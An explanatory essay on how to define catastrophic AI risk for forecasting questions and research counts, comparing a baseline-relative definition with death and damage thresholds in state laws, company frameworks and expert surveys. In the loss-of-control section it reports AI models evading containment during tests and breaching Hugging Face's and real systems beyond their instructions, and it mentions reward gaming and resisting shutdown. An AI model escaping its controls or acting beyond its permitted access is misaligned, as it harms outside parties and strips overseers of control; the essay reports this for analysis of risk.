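# Defining catastrophic AI risk so that research on it can be counted

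## Why the word "catastrophic" has to be fixed in advance

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale. Researchers worry, for example, that terrorists could start an epidemic with a pathogen that an AI system helped them make, or that an AI system could escape its developers' control. Much of the concern is about systems more capable than today's. Human-level AI could do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, about as well as they do, and superhuman AI would do it better.

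Some forecasts, bets and surveys are about how much research catastrophic AI risk attracts, and the answer depends heavily on what "catastrophic" covers. A reader who counts only papers on human extinction will get a smaller number than one who also counts papers on large cyberattacks. If the two bet on the result without first agreeing on a definition, each has a reason to prefer the definition that would win them the bet.

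Counting "AI safety" papers instead does not solve the problem, because people also disagree about what "AI safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses the term "Catastrophic Conception" for the widespread habit of defining the field as being only, or mainly, about catastrophic harms from future systems. Under this definition, nearly every safety paper is about catastrophe. But someone who thinks safety also includes stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice needs a rule for separating the papers about catastrophe from the rest.

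### How a forecasting question gets its answer

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a set of possible answers and, usually, a date by which one should have proved correct. Forecasters assign probabilities to the answers. Resolution means settling the question, or a bet on it, by declaring the answer. The resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding which answer fits the facts.

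The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) on Metaculus, a website where anyone may post forecasts, includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. The question opened in October 2018, closes on 1 January 2100 and is scheduled to be resolved at the end of that month. Whoever settles it will probably never have met the people who wrote it and will have only their wording to go on. The series defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, which a demographer could check. "Due to" is harder to check because it requires a causal test, a rule for deciding whether a harm counts as caused by AI.

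Who settles a question varies. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, contrasts Metaculus, which asks for explicit and rigorous questions, with the prediction market Manifold, which accepts almost any question. For questions that no public source will answer, the list relies on a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best judgement. A single trusted person can also fill this role.

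The rules for counting have to be set before the counting starts, whoever does it. Parallel's *Guidelines*, which accompany a forecasting company's dictionary of AI terms, say that nobody can score a forecast properly unless the conditions for resolving it were clear when the forecaster made it. The recommended dictionary entry therefore has a definition, examples and non-examples, and each release of the dictionary has a version number. A forecaster who cites a numbered version keeps its meanings, while one who cites no number gets the latest stable release and bears the risk that a term has changed in the meantime. Lagerros and Goldhaber, who created the dictionary with Metaculus users, want question writers to choose a specific definition of a disputed term or avoid it.

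The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) is a proposed question without any of this. Its title sets a limit of ten years, and its description is only a link to a news story. If a virus killed three million people and investigators found that its makers had used a chatbot for part of the laboratory work, the question would give no way to decide whether AI had caused the deaths. A commenter suggested asking instead what percentage of classes of catastrophe global AI regulations will aim to prevent by 2030, but that is a different question and hardly easier to resolve.

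### The comparative definition

One definition of catastrophe, which can be called the comparative definition, uses no numbers. It counts a harm as catastrophic if it is much worse than any harm current AI systems have caused and affects people other than the developer and its users. In a question about research on human-level or superhuman AI, this definition produces three clauses, all of which a paper must satisfy.

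One clause requires the harm to come from human-level or superhuman AI, so a study of accidents with today's delivery robots falls outside the definition, however many accidents there are. This boundary is less firm than it looks, since Parallel's *Dictionary* lists "Human Level AI" as a non-recommended term, along with "Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI), the common name for AI with roughly the range of abilities a person has.

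Putting figures into the definition helps only partly. Parallel discusses Open Philanthropy's definition of "high-level machine intelligence" as a computer system that can outperform the median-skilled employee in 95% of the occupations on an official US list, with six months of training or less, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. Changing any one of those three figures could make the definition describe a very different machine. A system that cost 10,000 times as much as an employee would be a scientific landmark that few firms could afford to use, while one that cost the same as an employee could replace much of the workforce. One remedy discussed was to write the figures into the term itself, as HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), so that every question writer has to state which figures they chose.

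Another clause requires the harm to be much worse than a baseline, the worst harm that current AI systems have already caused. There is no agreed value for "much", and the baseline depends on which date "current" refers to. Two people who bet in 2024 on the state of research in 2030 could take the baseline from either year. If an AI system caused a serious disaster in 2027, papers about harms of that size would count under the 2024 baseline but not under the 2030 one.

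The remaining clause requires that the victims include outsiders, meaning people who neither developed the system nor used it. This requirement is not met when a company's AI agent wipes the company's own records, or when a user falls ill after following a chatbot's advice. If the operator of an electricity grid hands control to an AI system and a city loses power, the clause is satisfied, because most of the people affected had no part in developing or using the system.

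### Events and research

People need a definition of catastrophe for two purposes. Some need to decide whether a catastrophe has happened, as the resolvers of the Metaculus question will. Others, such as those running bets or surveys on the amount of research, need to decide whether a piece of research is about such an event.

After a disaster, someone can add up the harm from casualties, bills and court records. But the harm a paper concerns may never occur, so the reader has to judge from the text how bad it would be and whom it would reach, sometimes from a sentence or two of introduction. Some papers never mention a disaster but may still help to prevent one, such as those on interpreting what goes on inside a neural network.

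The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) is an attempt to define research directly. Its first part covers analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of the types of research that could reduce the risk. An existential catastrophe is one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. The examples include work that specifies which properties of AI systems make such a catastrophe more or less likely, and how to measure those properties. A paper could fit that description without depicting any particular disaster.

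Forecasters have also drafted counting questions, which differ in what they would count. *AI safety forecasting questions* includes one about the share of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that will be on safety or alignment (work on making AI systems do what people intend). Another is about how many of the fifty most cited machine-learning papers of 2025 will mention safety, takeover risk or alignment, which is close to a keyword count. A third would have a panel of specialists judge what share of a random sample of self-described alignment papers is relevant to the risk of an AI takeover. A paper that mentions alignment in its abstract but doesn't discuss takeover would be included in the keyword count but rejected by the panel.

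A competition held in 2020 by Ought, a research organisation, showed how much can depend on one phrase. Entrants had to predict the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's final forecast of when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. Shah imagined talking to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia, and noting whether each person's work was related to AGI, whether they broadly understood the main safety concerns, and whether they agreed that at least one unsolved problem ought to hold up the building of superintelligent AI. He had to forecast when half of those whose work was related to AGI would also meet the other two conditions.

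One entrant saw that the answer depended heavily on how "related to AGI" was read. A broad reading would count many language researchers whom a narrow one would exclude. According to another entrant, hardly any language researchers understood the safety concerns, let alone shared them. Suppose 400 researchers count on the narrow reading and 200 of them agree. The fraction is then one half, and the question is resolved. If the broad reading adds 600 language researchers, of whom 60 agree, the fraction falls to 260 out of 1,000, or 26%, and a majority may be decades away. The first entrant had to guess, and put 75% on the broad reading. Shah then confirmed the broad reading in a reply, but people settling a bet years later may not have such confirmation.

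### How questions go wrong

Most experience with writing resolution criteria comes from questions about events. In 2019 a group of forecasters released a database of 76 questions about AI progress, with resolution conditions, and classified the types of faults they had encountered in earlier questions, including some of their own. Four of these types also apply to counting research.

*Ambiguity* is the use of a term with several meanings. "AGI" is one of the group's examples. "Catastrophic" is also ambiguous, so two readers can agree on everything a paper contains and still disagree about whether it counts as research on catastrophic AI risk.

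*Underspecification* is a gap in the rules. The group imagined a question that resolves as yes if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. The rule doesn't cover an article that finds the software better at transcribing personnel meetings but worse at most other things. Someone counting papers on catastrophic AI risk would have the same problem with a report that has one chapter on deepfake fraud and one on loss of control over AI.

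*Spurious resolution* happens when a case meets the wording of a question or definition but not its intent. The group adapted an example from a real forecasting project, which asked whether an incident in the South China Sea, a region that several states dispute, would cause loss of life by 2018. If a battleship had accidentally run over a fishing boat, the answer would have been yes. Similarly, a study of faster image labelling could be counted as research on catastrophic AI risk because its opening sentence mentions human extinction.

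*Trivial pathways* are routes to an answer that have little to do with the thing of interest. Suppose a forecaster tried to predict when an AI without hardcoded knowledge would first play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level. They would find that few people cared about the yearly competition and that performance had even declined. The date then depended on whether anyone with money and skill would bother, and hardly at all on how difficult the problem was. Similarly, a count of papers on catastrophic risk can double because conferences accept twice as many papers. Counting them as a share of all papers corrects for that, but not for researchers who adopt the word "catastrophic" because a funder likes it.

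The political scientist Allan Dafoe considers a question good if P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) are both close to 1, where E is the event that matters and Y is the event that the question resolves as yes. The same conditions apply to sorting papers, with E for "the paper really is about catastrophic risk" and Y for "the rules count it", but here the second probability needs to be very close to 1. Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers are about catastrophic risk, and a rule catches 95 of them but wrongly admits 2% of the others, or 198 papers. The rule classifies about 98% of the papers correctly, yet it counts 293 as being about catastrophic risk, almost three times the true figure.

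### A near miss in June 2026

Rules can also exclude a case that some forecasters would have included. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred the AI company Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees without citizenship, and the company disabled the models altogether (Fortune, 2026). Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that Anthropic had released the models three days before the order and that officials had apparently found ways past their safeguards. The department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

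In a survey that closed two days before the order, experts estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the survey, treats the order as falling short of the criterion because the government acted after the release, but an order on the Monday might have met it.

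The criterion was arguably too narrow, since a government had taken two of the most advanced models away from much of the public within three days, which is at least close to what the question was about. But blocking a release and cutting off a product already on sale are different uses of power. Some of the forecasters who expected a late date had based their forecasts entirely on this distinction, arguing that governments typically regulate the use of a system and leave its release alone. The institute could apply the distinction without difficulty because it was in the criteria before anyone knew about the order. Had the question been about "restricting an AI model", the institute would have had to choose an interpretation after the event, knowing which forecasters would gain from each.

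There are several ways to define catastrophic harm. The comparative definition compares a harm with the worst that current AI systems have done and requires that it affect outsiders. A threshold definition sets a number of deaths or a sum of money. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, sets its threshold for a catastrophe at the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. An outcome definition specifies a kind of result, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, and judges often have to decide whether a case fits.

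## The case for comparing with the harm of current systems

The main attraction of the comparative definition is that nobody has to choose a number. Someone who sets the threshold for a catastrophe at a million deaths has to explain why an epidemic that kills 900,000 people is not a catastrophe, and no fact about epidemics or AI can justify that cutoff. The figures in use also differ widely. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses one figure in its safety policy and much lower ones in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document about its legal duties. With the comparative definition, a reader only has to judge whether a harm would be much worse than any harm AI systems have caused so far.

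Counts of deaths and dollars also miss some of the outcomes that people fear most. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes a permanent dystopian society among the disasters from which humanity could not recover. It also discusses rulers who use censorship and mass surveillance to make their power irreversible, and competitive pressures that lead companies and armies to cede control to AI systems. In any of these cases, the death toll might be low and the economy might grow. Most people would still think such a world far worse than one in which chatbots sometimes give bad advice, and they could make that judgment without putting a dollar value on lost freedom.

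The comparative definition suits research papers for a similar reason. A technical safety paper usually studies a mechanism. For example, a paper on proxy gaming, in which an AI system pursues a flawed objective to an extreme, might measure how often a model exploits errors in its scoring, and add in the introduction that the same behaviour in a far more capable system could cause people to lose control of it. The paper is unlikely to estimate how many people would die. If the definition set a threshold of a million deaths, readers would have to make up their own estimates, which would probably differ. Under the comparative definition, they only have to decide whether losing control of such a system would be much worse than the harm AI has done so far.

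The definition also fits what researchers on advanced AI say they are worried about. Hendrycks and colleagues sort the risks by source: malicious use, competition between countries or companies, accidents within organisations, and "rogue" AI systems that their developers cannot control. For each source, they describe how small, concrete examples might escalate. In 2022, for instance, researchers altered a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The experiment produced only a list of molecules, but the worry is that terrorists could obtain a weapon of mass destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which a cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800 without any help from AI. A similar group with a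 capable AI assistant might be able to start a pandemic that killed millions.

Both examples concern the gap between the harm that has happened and the harm that could happen, and the comparative definition is based on that gap. The wording matches the definition less closely. Hendrycks and colleagues write of devastating consequences for "vast numbers of people" and compare AI's destructive potential with that of nuclear weapons, not with the harm from present AI systems. They also include some risks from present-day systems, which a question about human-level AI would leave out. Their paper is a single survey by three researchers at the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce such risks, so it is good evidence of what people in that field fear but much weaker evidence about machine-learning researchers in general.

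### Size and reach

Apart from the clause about human-level AI, the comparative definition has one clause on the size of a harm and one on its reach. Under these two clauses, a harm counts as catastrophic only if it is both large enough and widespread enough.

| | Developer and users only | Outsiders too |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable to present harm | Not catastrophic: a developer's lost data; wrong medical advice to one user | Not catastrophic: a false arrest after a face-recognition error; a limited escape by an AI system |
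| Much worse than present harm | Not catastrophic: enormous harm confined to users | Catastrophic: an engineered pandemic; a lasting escape from human control |

The lost data and the medical advice harm no outsiders, and the harm is also too small to count as catastrophic. A small company that loses its files might go bankrupt, but this is an ordinary kind of software accident. The death of a user who follows the advice would matter as much as any other death, but current systems can already cause harm of that size.

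A false arrest based on face recognition is different because it harms someone other than the user. The police use the software, and the person they arrest may never have heard of it. Months in jail for someone else's crime is a grave injustice, and research on preventing it is plainly worthwhile. That research does not count as research on catastrophe here, because police forces already use face recognition and the harm from its mistakes is part of the baseline.

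An engineered pandemic meets both conditions, since a pathogen spreads regardless of who used an AI system to make it. Hendrycks and colleagues point to omicron, a variant of COVID-19 that infected about a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery. COVID-19 killed millions of people despite quarantines and lockdowns, and an engineered pathogen could be deadlier or spread more easily than a natural one.

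Loss of control is harder to classify because it varies so much in scale. OpenAI describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If that happened permanently with a superhuman system with its own aims, everyone would be exposed to the consequences, and the case would belong in the same category as the pandemic.

In a much smaller escape in 2026, OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them during internal security tests with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules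 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

Hugging Face had neither built the models nor set them running, so the harm reached an outsider. OpenAI took the breach seriously enough to pause some of its training for two weeks. But a security breach is far less harmful than a pandemic, and it belongs in the same cell as the false arrest. This favours the comparative definition, because a rule that counted every case of a model evading its developer's controls would put the Hugging Face breach in the same class as a permanent loss of control over superhuman AI.

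A paper's place in the grid depends on the harm that the research is meant to help prevent, which may be in a different cell from the paper's examples. An engineer might study the Hugging Face breach and recommend better network isolation to prevent another breach like it. That paper would not count as research on catastrophic risk. It would count if it instead used the breach as evidence that no existing form of containment would hold a superhuman system, and proposed a new one.

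### OpenAI's "net new" requirement

The closest parallel in a company's rules is a requirement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company decides which dangerous capabilities to monitor and what safeguards they need. OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly inspired:

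- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, would enable a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can construct or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible scenario that would lead to severe harm, which OpenAI puts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
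- Net new: the outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with "existing tools and resources" but "without access to frontier AI".
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

In the definition of "net new", "as described" covers doing something "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", and the existing tools are, for example, those "available as of 2021". Three areas currently meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

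"Net new" and the comparative definition both leave out familiar dangers, but OpenAI compares an outcome with what people could do without frontier AI, while the comparative definition compares it with what AI systems have actually done. Suppose that in 2021 only a well-equipped state laboratory could have caused an outbreak that killed 50,000 people, and that an AI system now enables a novice to cause the same outbreak. The outcome is net new because the attacker has changed, even though the number of deaths has not. The comparative definition ignores who the attacker is and compares only the 50,000 deaths with the baseline.

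The two can also disagree in the other direction. If a nuclear-armed government destroyed a foreign city today with an AI system choosing the target, the outcome would not be net new, because the government could have done the same in 2021 without the system. It would still be much worse than any harm from current AI, so it would satisfy the size clause if the AI system counted as the cause. "Net new" therefore includes a rough causal test, which anyone using the comparative definition has to add.

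The fixed date is the most useful part of the parallel. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a 2021 baseline excludes it and everything since. OpenAI uses the same date in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which measures a model's help to novices against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Its threshold for self-improvement uses its researchers' productivity in 2024 as the baseline. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with the one before. If every release made an attack 20% easier than the last, no single step would look alarming, but after ten releases the attack would be about six times easier. OpenAI's wording is weak because "e.g." makes 2021 only an example, in a sentence that also contains the word "currently". People settling a bet would need 2021 to be the stated baseline.

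The other criteria would be a poor guide to counting research. OpenAI treats a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown as a "Research Category" because it does not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company deals with persuasion outside the framework. A company has good reason not to set thresholds for capabilities it cannot measure. But a count limited to measurable risks would exclude papers that try to find out how to measure a risk, and these may be some of the most important ones.

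The second version of the framework, from 2025, still seems to be the latest. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, and Axios reported that the rewriting had begun. But on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied the cybersecurity threshold to a new model using the 2025 wording, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the model under the same framework two days later. At the end of that month the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its items from 7 October to 9 November. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document and keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats.

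### How much worse is "much worse"?

The word "much" could mean ten times as bad as the baseline, or a thousand times, or bad in a different way.

Suppose the worst harm from current systems were an accident with 20 deaths. Ten times that is 200 deaths, about as many as in the crash of a large airliner, and a thousand times is 20,000. A pandemic that killed five million people would easily pass either threshold. An AI-assisted repeat of the Tokyo subway attack, with 13 deaths, would fall below even the baseline if only deaths counted. If ten serious injuries count as one death, the attack's 5,800 injuries add 580, and the total of 593 is about thirty times the baseline. The attack would then be catastrophic under the tenfold threshold but not under the thousandfold one.

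Ratios like these also make little sense for some harms. A thousand false arrests might be a thousand times as harmful as one, but a permanent surveillance state is not obviously a multiple of any harm that AI has done. Reading "much worse" as "different in kind" is appealing because it doesn't require a ratio. OpenAI's framework makes a similar distinction, in which a "High" capability significantly increases existing risks, whereas a "Critical" one could open up a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent".

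But difference in kind is not, on its own, a reliable guide to whether a harm is catastrophic. The Hugging Face breach was arguably a new kind of event, and it was not a catastrophe. A million false arrests would be the same kind of harm as one, but far worse. OpenAI's distinction is also about what a model can do, and a model can have an unprecedented capability without having caused unprecedented harm. The company judged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and released it with extra safeguards, but the release did not by itself change the worst harm that AI had caused.

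A defender of the comparative definition can do better by combining the two readings. A harm would count as much worse than the baseline if people would rather have the worst harm so far happen a thousand times than have the new harm happen once. For deaths, this gives the same answer as multiplication. It also works when there is no number to multiply. For example, most people would presumably accept a thousand breaches like the one at Hugging Face to avoid permanently losing control of superhuman AI. A difference in kind is the extreme case, in which no number of repetitions of the earlier harm would be as bad as the new one.

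A thousandfold margin over current harm is better than a tenfold one because nobody knows exactly how much harm AI systems have caused. People dispute whether an AI system caused a particular death, so their estimates of the total could easily differ by a factor of ten. An error that large would eliminate a tenfold margin but would reduce a thousandfold margin only to a hundredfold.

This does bring back a figure as arbitrary as a million deaths. The best defence is that its exact value may hardly matter. Suppose that out of 1,000 papers, 300 concern harms more than a thousand times worse than the baseline and 20 concern harms between ten and a thousand times worse. Lowering the multiple that counts as "much" worse from a thousand to ten would raise the count only from 300 to 320, which would change the outcome of few bets. If 200 papers were in the middle range, the count would rise to 500,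 and the choice of multiple could decide who won. The dangers that Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise, such as pandemics and permanent loss of control, are mostly above the middle range, but a survey of catastrophic risks would naturally concentrate there. Papers on cyberattacks or accidents with autonomous weapons could well be in the middle. The parties to a bet could find out by sorting a small sample before they agreed on terms. If many papers fell in that range, they would have to write the multiple into the resolution criteria.

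## Definitions by number of deaths or cost of damage

A threshold definition sets a minimum number of deaths or cost of damage in advance. The parties to a bet might agree, for instance, that a harm is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people. The figure is still arbitrary, but they only have to argue about it once, before either knows which figure would help them win.

Once the figure is set, people outside the bet can apply the rule. Registrars record deaths and insurers record losses, so even someone who thinks the whole subject is absurd can look up a disaster's toll and compare it with the figure. Under the comparative definition, two careful people could disagree about whether the harm was "much" worse than the baseline, and neither could prove the other wrong.

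Legislators also want a numerical threshold because a company that risks a fine has to know in advance what the law covers. If the law covered any harm "much worse" than those from current systems, a developer's duties would depend on accidents at other companies that it might know little about.

A numerical threshold also stays the same as AI improves, whereas a baseline set by the worst accident so far rises whenever a worse one happens. Fixing the baseline at a particular date would solve this problem, but the toll of the worst accident up to that date would then be a numerical threshold too.

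### The figures in use

Three American states have written a threshold into law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's amended law, which replaces a 2025 version, has the same figures (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

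Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it is the first state AI law to require independent audits. The bill's text (Illinois General Assembly) also sets thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the definition "virtually identical" to the other two. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a report by the think tank AEI, covers the same three states.

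Companies subject to these laws have chosen very different figures for their own policies. In one policy, OpenAI set the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safeguards for lesser harms. But its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses 50 deaths and $1 billion, and OpenAI warns there that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

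The two thresholds are less inconsistent than they look because they have different consequences. Under SB 53, a large developer whose model poses a catastrophic risk must assess the risk and publish a summary of the results. If a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and few companies would agree to do that over a risk of 51 injuries.

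Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), but it has not adopted the state's figure as its own. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, and leaves the legal definition to separate documents. The closest it comes to a threshold is a footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons, which sets the scale at that of COVID-19 or worse. The number of deaths this implies is still uncertain, since official counts put the pandemic's toll at about seven million and estimates based on excess deaths are at least twice as high.

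Forecasting studies have used a much higher threshold. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its 169 participants predicted long-term risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that some were experts on the risks and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The institute used the same 10% figure in 2026 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), along with a far lower one for a smaller event.

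| Date | Body | Figure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Deciding which risks developers must assess and disclose |
| In force from January 2027 | New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California |
| July 2026 | Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, with independent audits |
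| May 2026 | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage | Complying with the law |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Choosing which capabilities to track |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No general figure; COVID-19 or worse for novel weapons | Voluntary safety policy |
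| Mid-2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | Expert forecasts |
| 2022 and 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | More than 10% of people within five years | Tournament and expert forecasts |

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a tenth of humanity is 820 million, roughly 16 million times the 50 deaths in the state laws. An epidemic that killed five million people would cause 100,000 times as many deaths as California's threshold, but less than a hundredth of the tournament's.

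California and the institute also weigh money against lives very differently. California treats $1 billion as equivalent to 50 casualties, or $20 million each. For its smaller event, the institute treats $100 billion as equivalent to 50 deaths, or $2 billion each. A cyberattack that destroyed $50 billion of property and killed nobody would do fifty times the damage in California's limit but half of that in the institute's.

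Joining two figures with "or" also means that deaths and damage are never added together. An accident that killed 40 people and destroyed $700 million of property would fall below both of California's limits, even though most people would consider it worse than one that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a question on the prediction market Manifold that combines the two by counting each death as $10 million of damage, with a total of $1 billion as the threshold. The 40 deaths then add $400 million, which brings the accident to $1.1 billion and above the threshold. This method requires the question's author to state openly what a life is worth, which the state laws avoid.

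### California's definition, clause by clause

The Californian definition concerns a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer has to address the risk before anyone is hurt. The risk must come from developing, storing, using or deploying a "frontier model", which is a model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 computing operations and adaptable to many kinds of task. This excludes specialised systems, even dangerous ones. For example, the medicine-design system that produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in 2022 would probably not have qualified.

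The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. The harm can be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and deaths and serious injuries count equally. If a frontier model had given the cult expert help, the attack on the Tokyo subway would have passed this threshold only narrowly, since 13 people died and around 50 were seriously injured. Hendrycks and colleagues describe all 5,800 of the injured as seriously hurt, but most had mild or temporary symptoms. The opening summary of the Assembly committee's analysis describes the threshold as more than 50 deaths, and the attack would not have qualified under that wording. OpenAI's compliance document also mentions only fatalities. Questions about SB 53 should therefore use the figure in the law, not one from a summary.

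Only damage to property, or loss of it, counts towards the law's other limit, $1 billion. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If hackers did $300 million of damage to a company's property and its shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $300 million would count. A power cut that closed a city's shops for a week might cost billions in lost sales but damage very little property.

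All the harm has to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

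The law also excludes some risks. It doesn't count information that a model provides if people could find it in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model, which resembles OpenAI's "net new" requirement. It also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

SB 53's list of qualifying incidents excludes more events than its death threshold does. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what might cause an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the most common answers were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. If an AI system misread a sensor at a waterworks and 200 people died, SB 53 would probably not apply, because nobody made a weapon, an accident is not murder, and the system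 may have stayed under its operators' control. A cyberattack would not count if a human hacker supervised each step, and a lawful American military operation would be exempt. SB 53 therefore excludes many of the events the panel had in mind, although the survey and the law both use a threshold of 50 deaths.

The legislature changed several of these clauses in the summer of 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes a bill with a threshold of 100 people that covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack and harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By 5 September the legislature had lowered the threshold to 50, though nothing about AI had changed in those two months to make 50 a better estimate of where catastrophe begins. It had also limited the cyberattack clause to unsupervised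 attacks and deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". The lower threshold widened the definition, while most of the other changes narrowed it, partly to meet opponents' concerns.

The threshold in California's definition of "catastrophic risk" may now last longer than the rest of the law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These terms determine which models and companies the law covers. The review does not include "catastrophic risk", though the legislature could still amend it. This helps forecasters who want a stable figure, but they should still cite the law as of a particular date, because a new definition of "frontier model" could change which disasters count.

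The definition gives no base year for its dollar threshold, so inflation lowers the threshold in real terms. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys now. Some question writers deal with this by specifying the dollars of a particular year.

Official records may also be of limited help to outsiders. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's annual summaries will be anonymized and aggregated. Newspapers would certainly report 51 deaths, but they might not learn about the theft of $1.2 billion in trade secrets.

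### How the figure changes the forecast

LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 shows how much the forecast probability depends on the threshold. The median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. For the death of more than a tenth of humanity in an AI-related catastrophe, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, whereas in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

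A campaigner could therefore accurately report that experts think an AI catastrophe is more likely than not by 2050, and an opponent could just as accurately cite the same survey to show that they put the risk at 5% or less. The threshold affects the forecast more than the pace of progress does. Going from slow to rapid progress multiplies the forecast for the larger event by five, while going from the larger event to the smaller one multiplies the forecast by at least twelve. This comparison is rough because the 62% does not assume either pace.

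The forecasts for other dates differ just as widely. Experts and superforecasters both gave the smaller event, if it happens, an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies a probability of about 31% for the median expert. For the larger event, the experts' median was 0.08% by 2030 with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, rising to 2% and 10% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, they gave a 15% chance to a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

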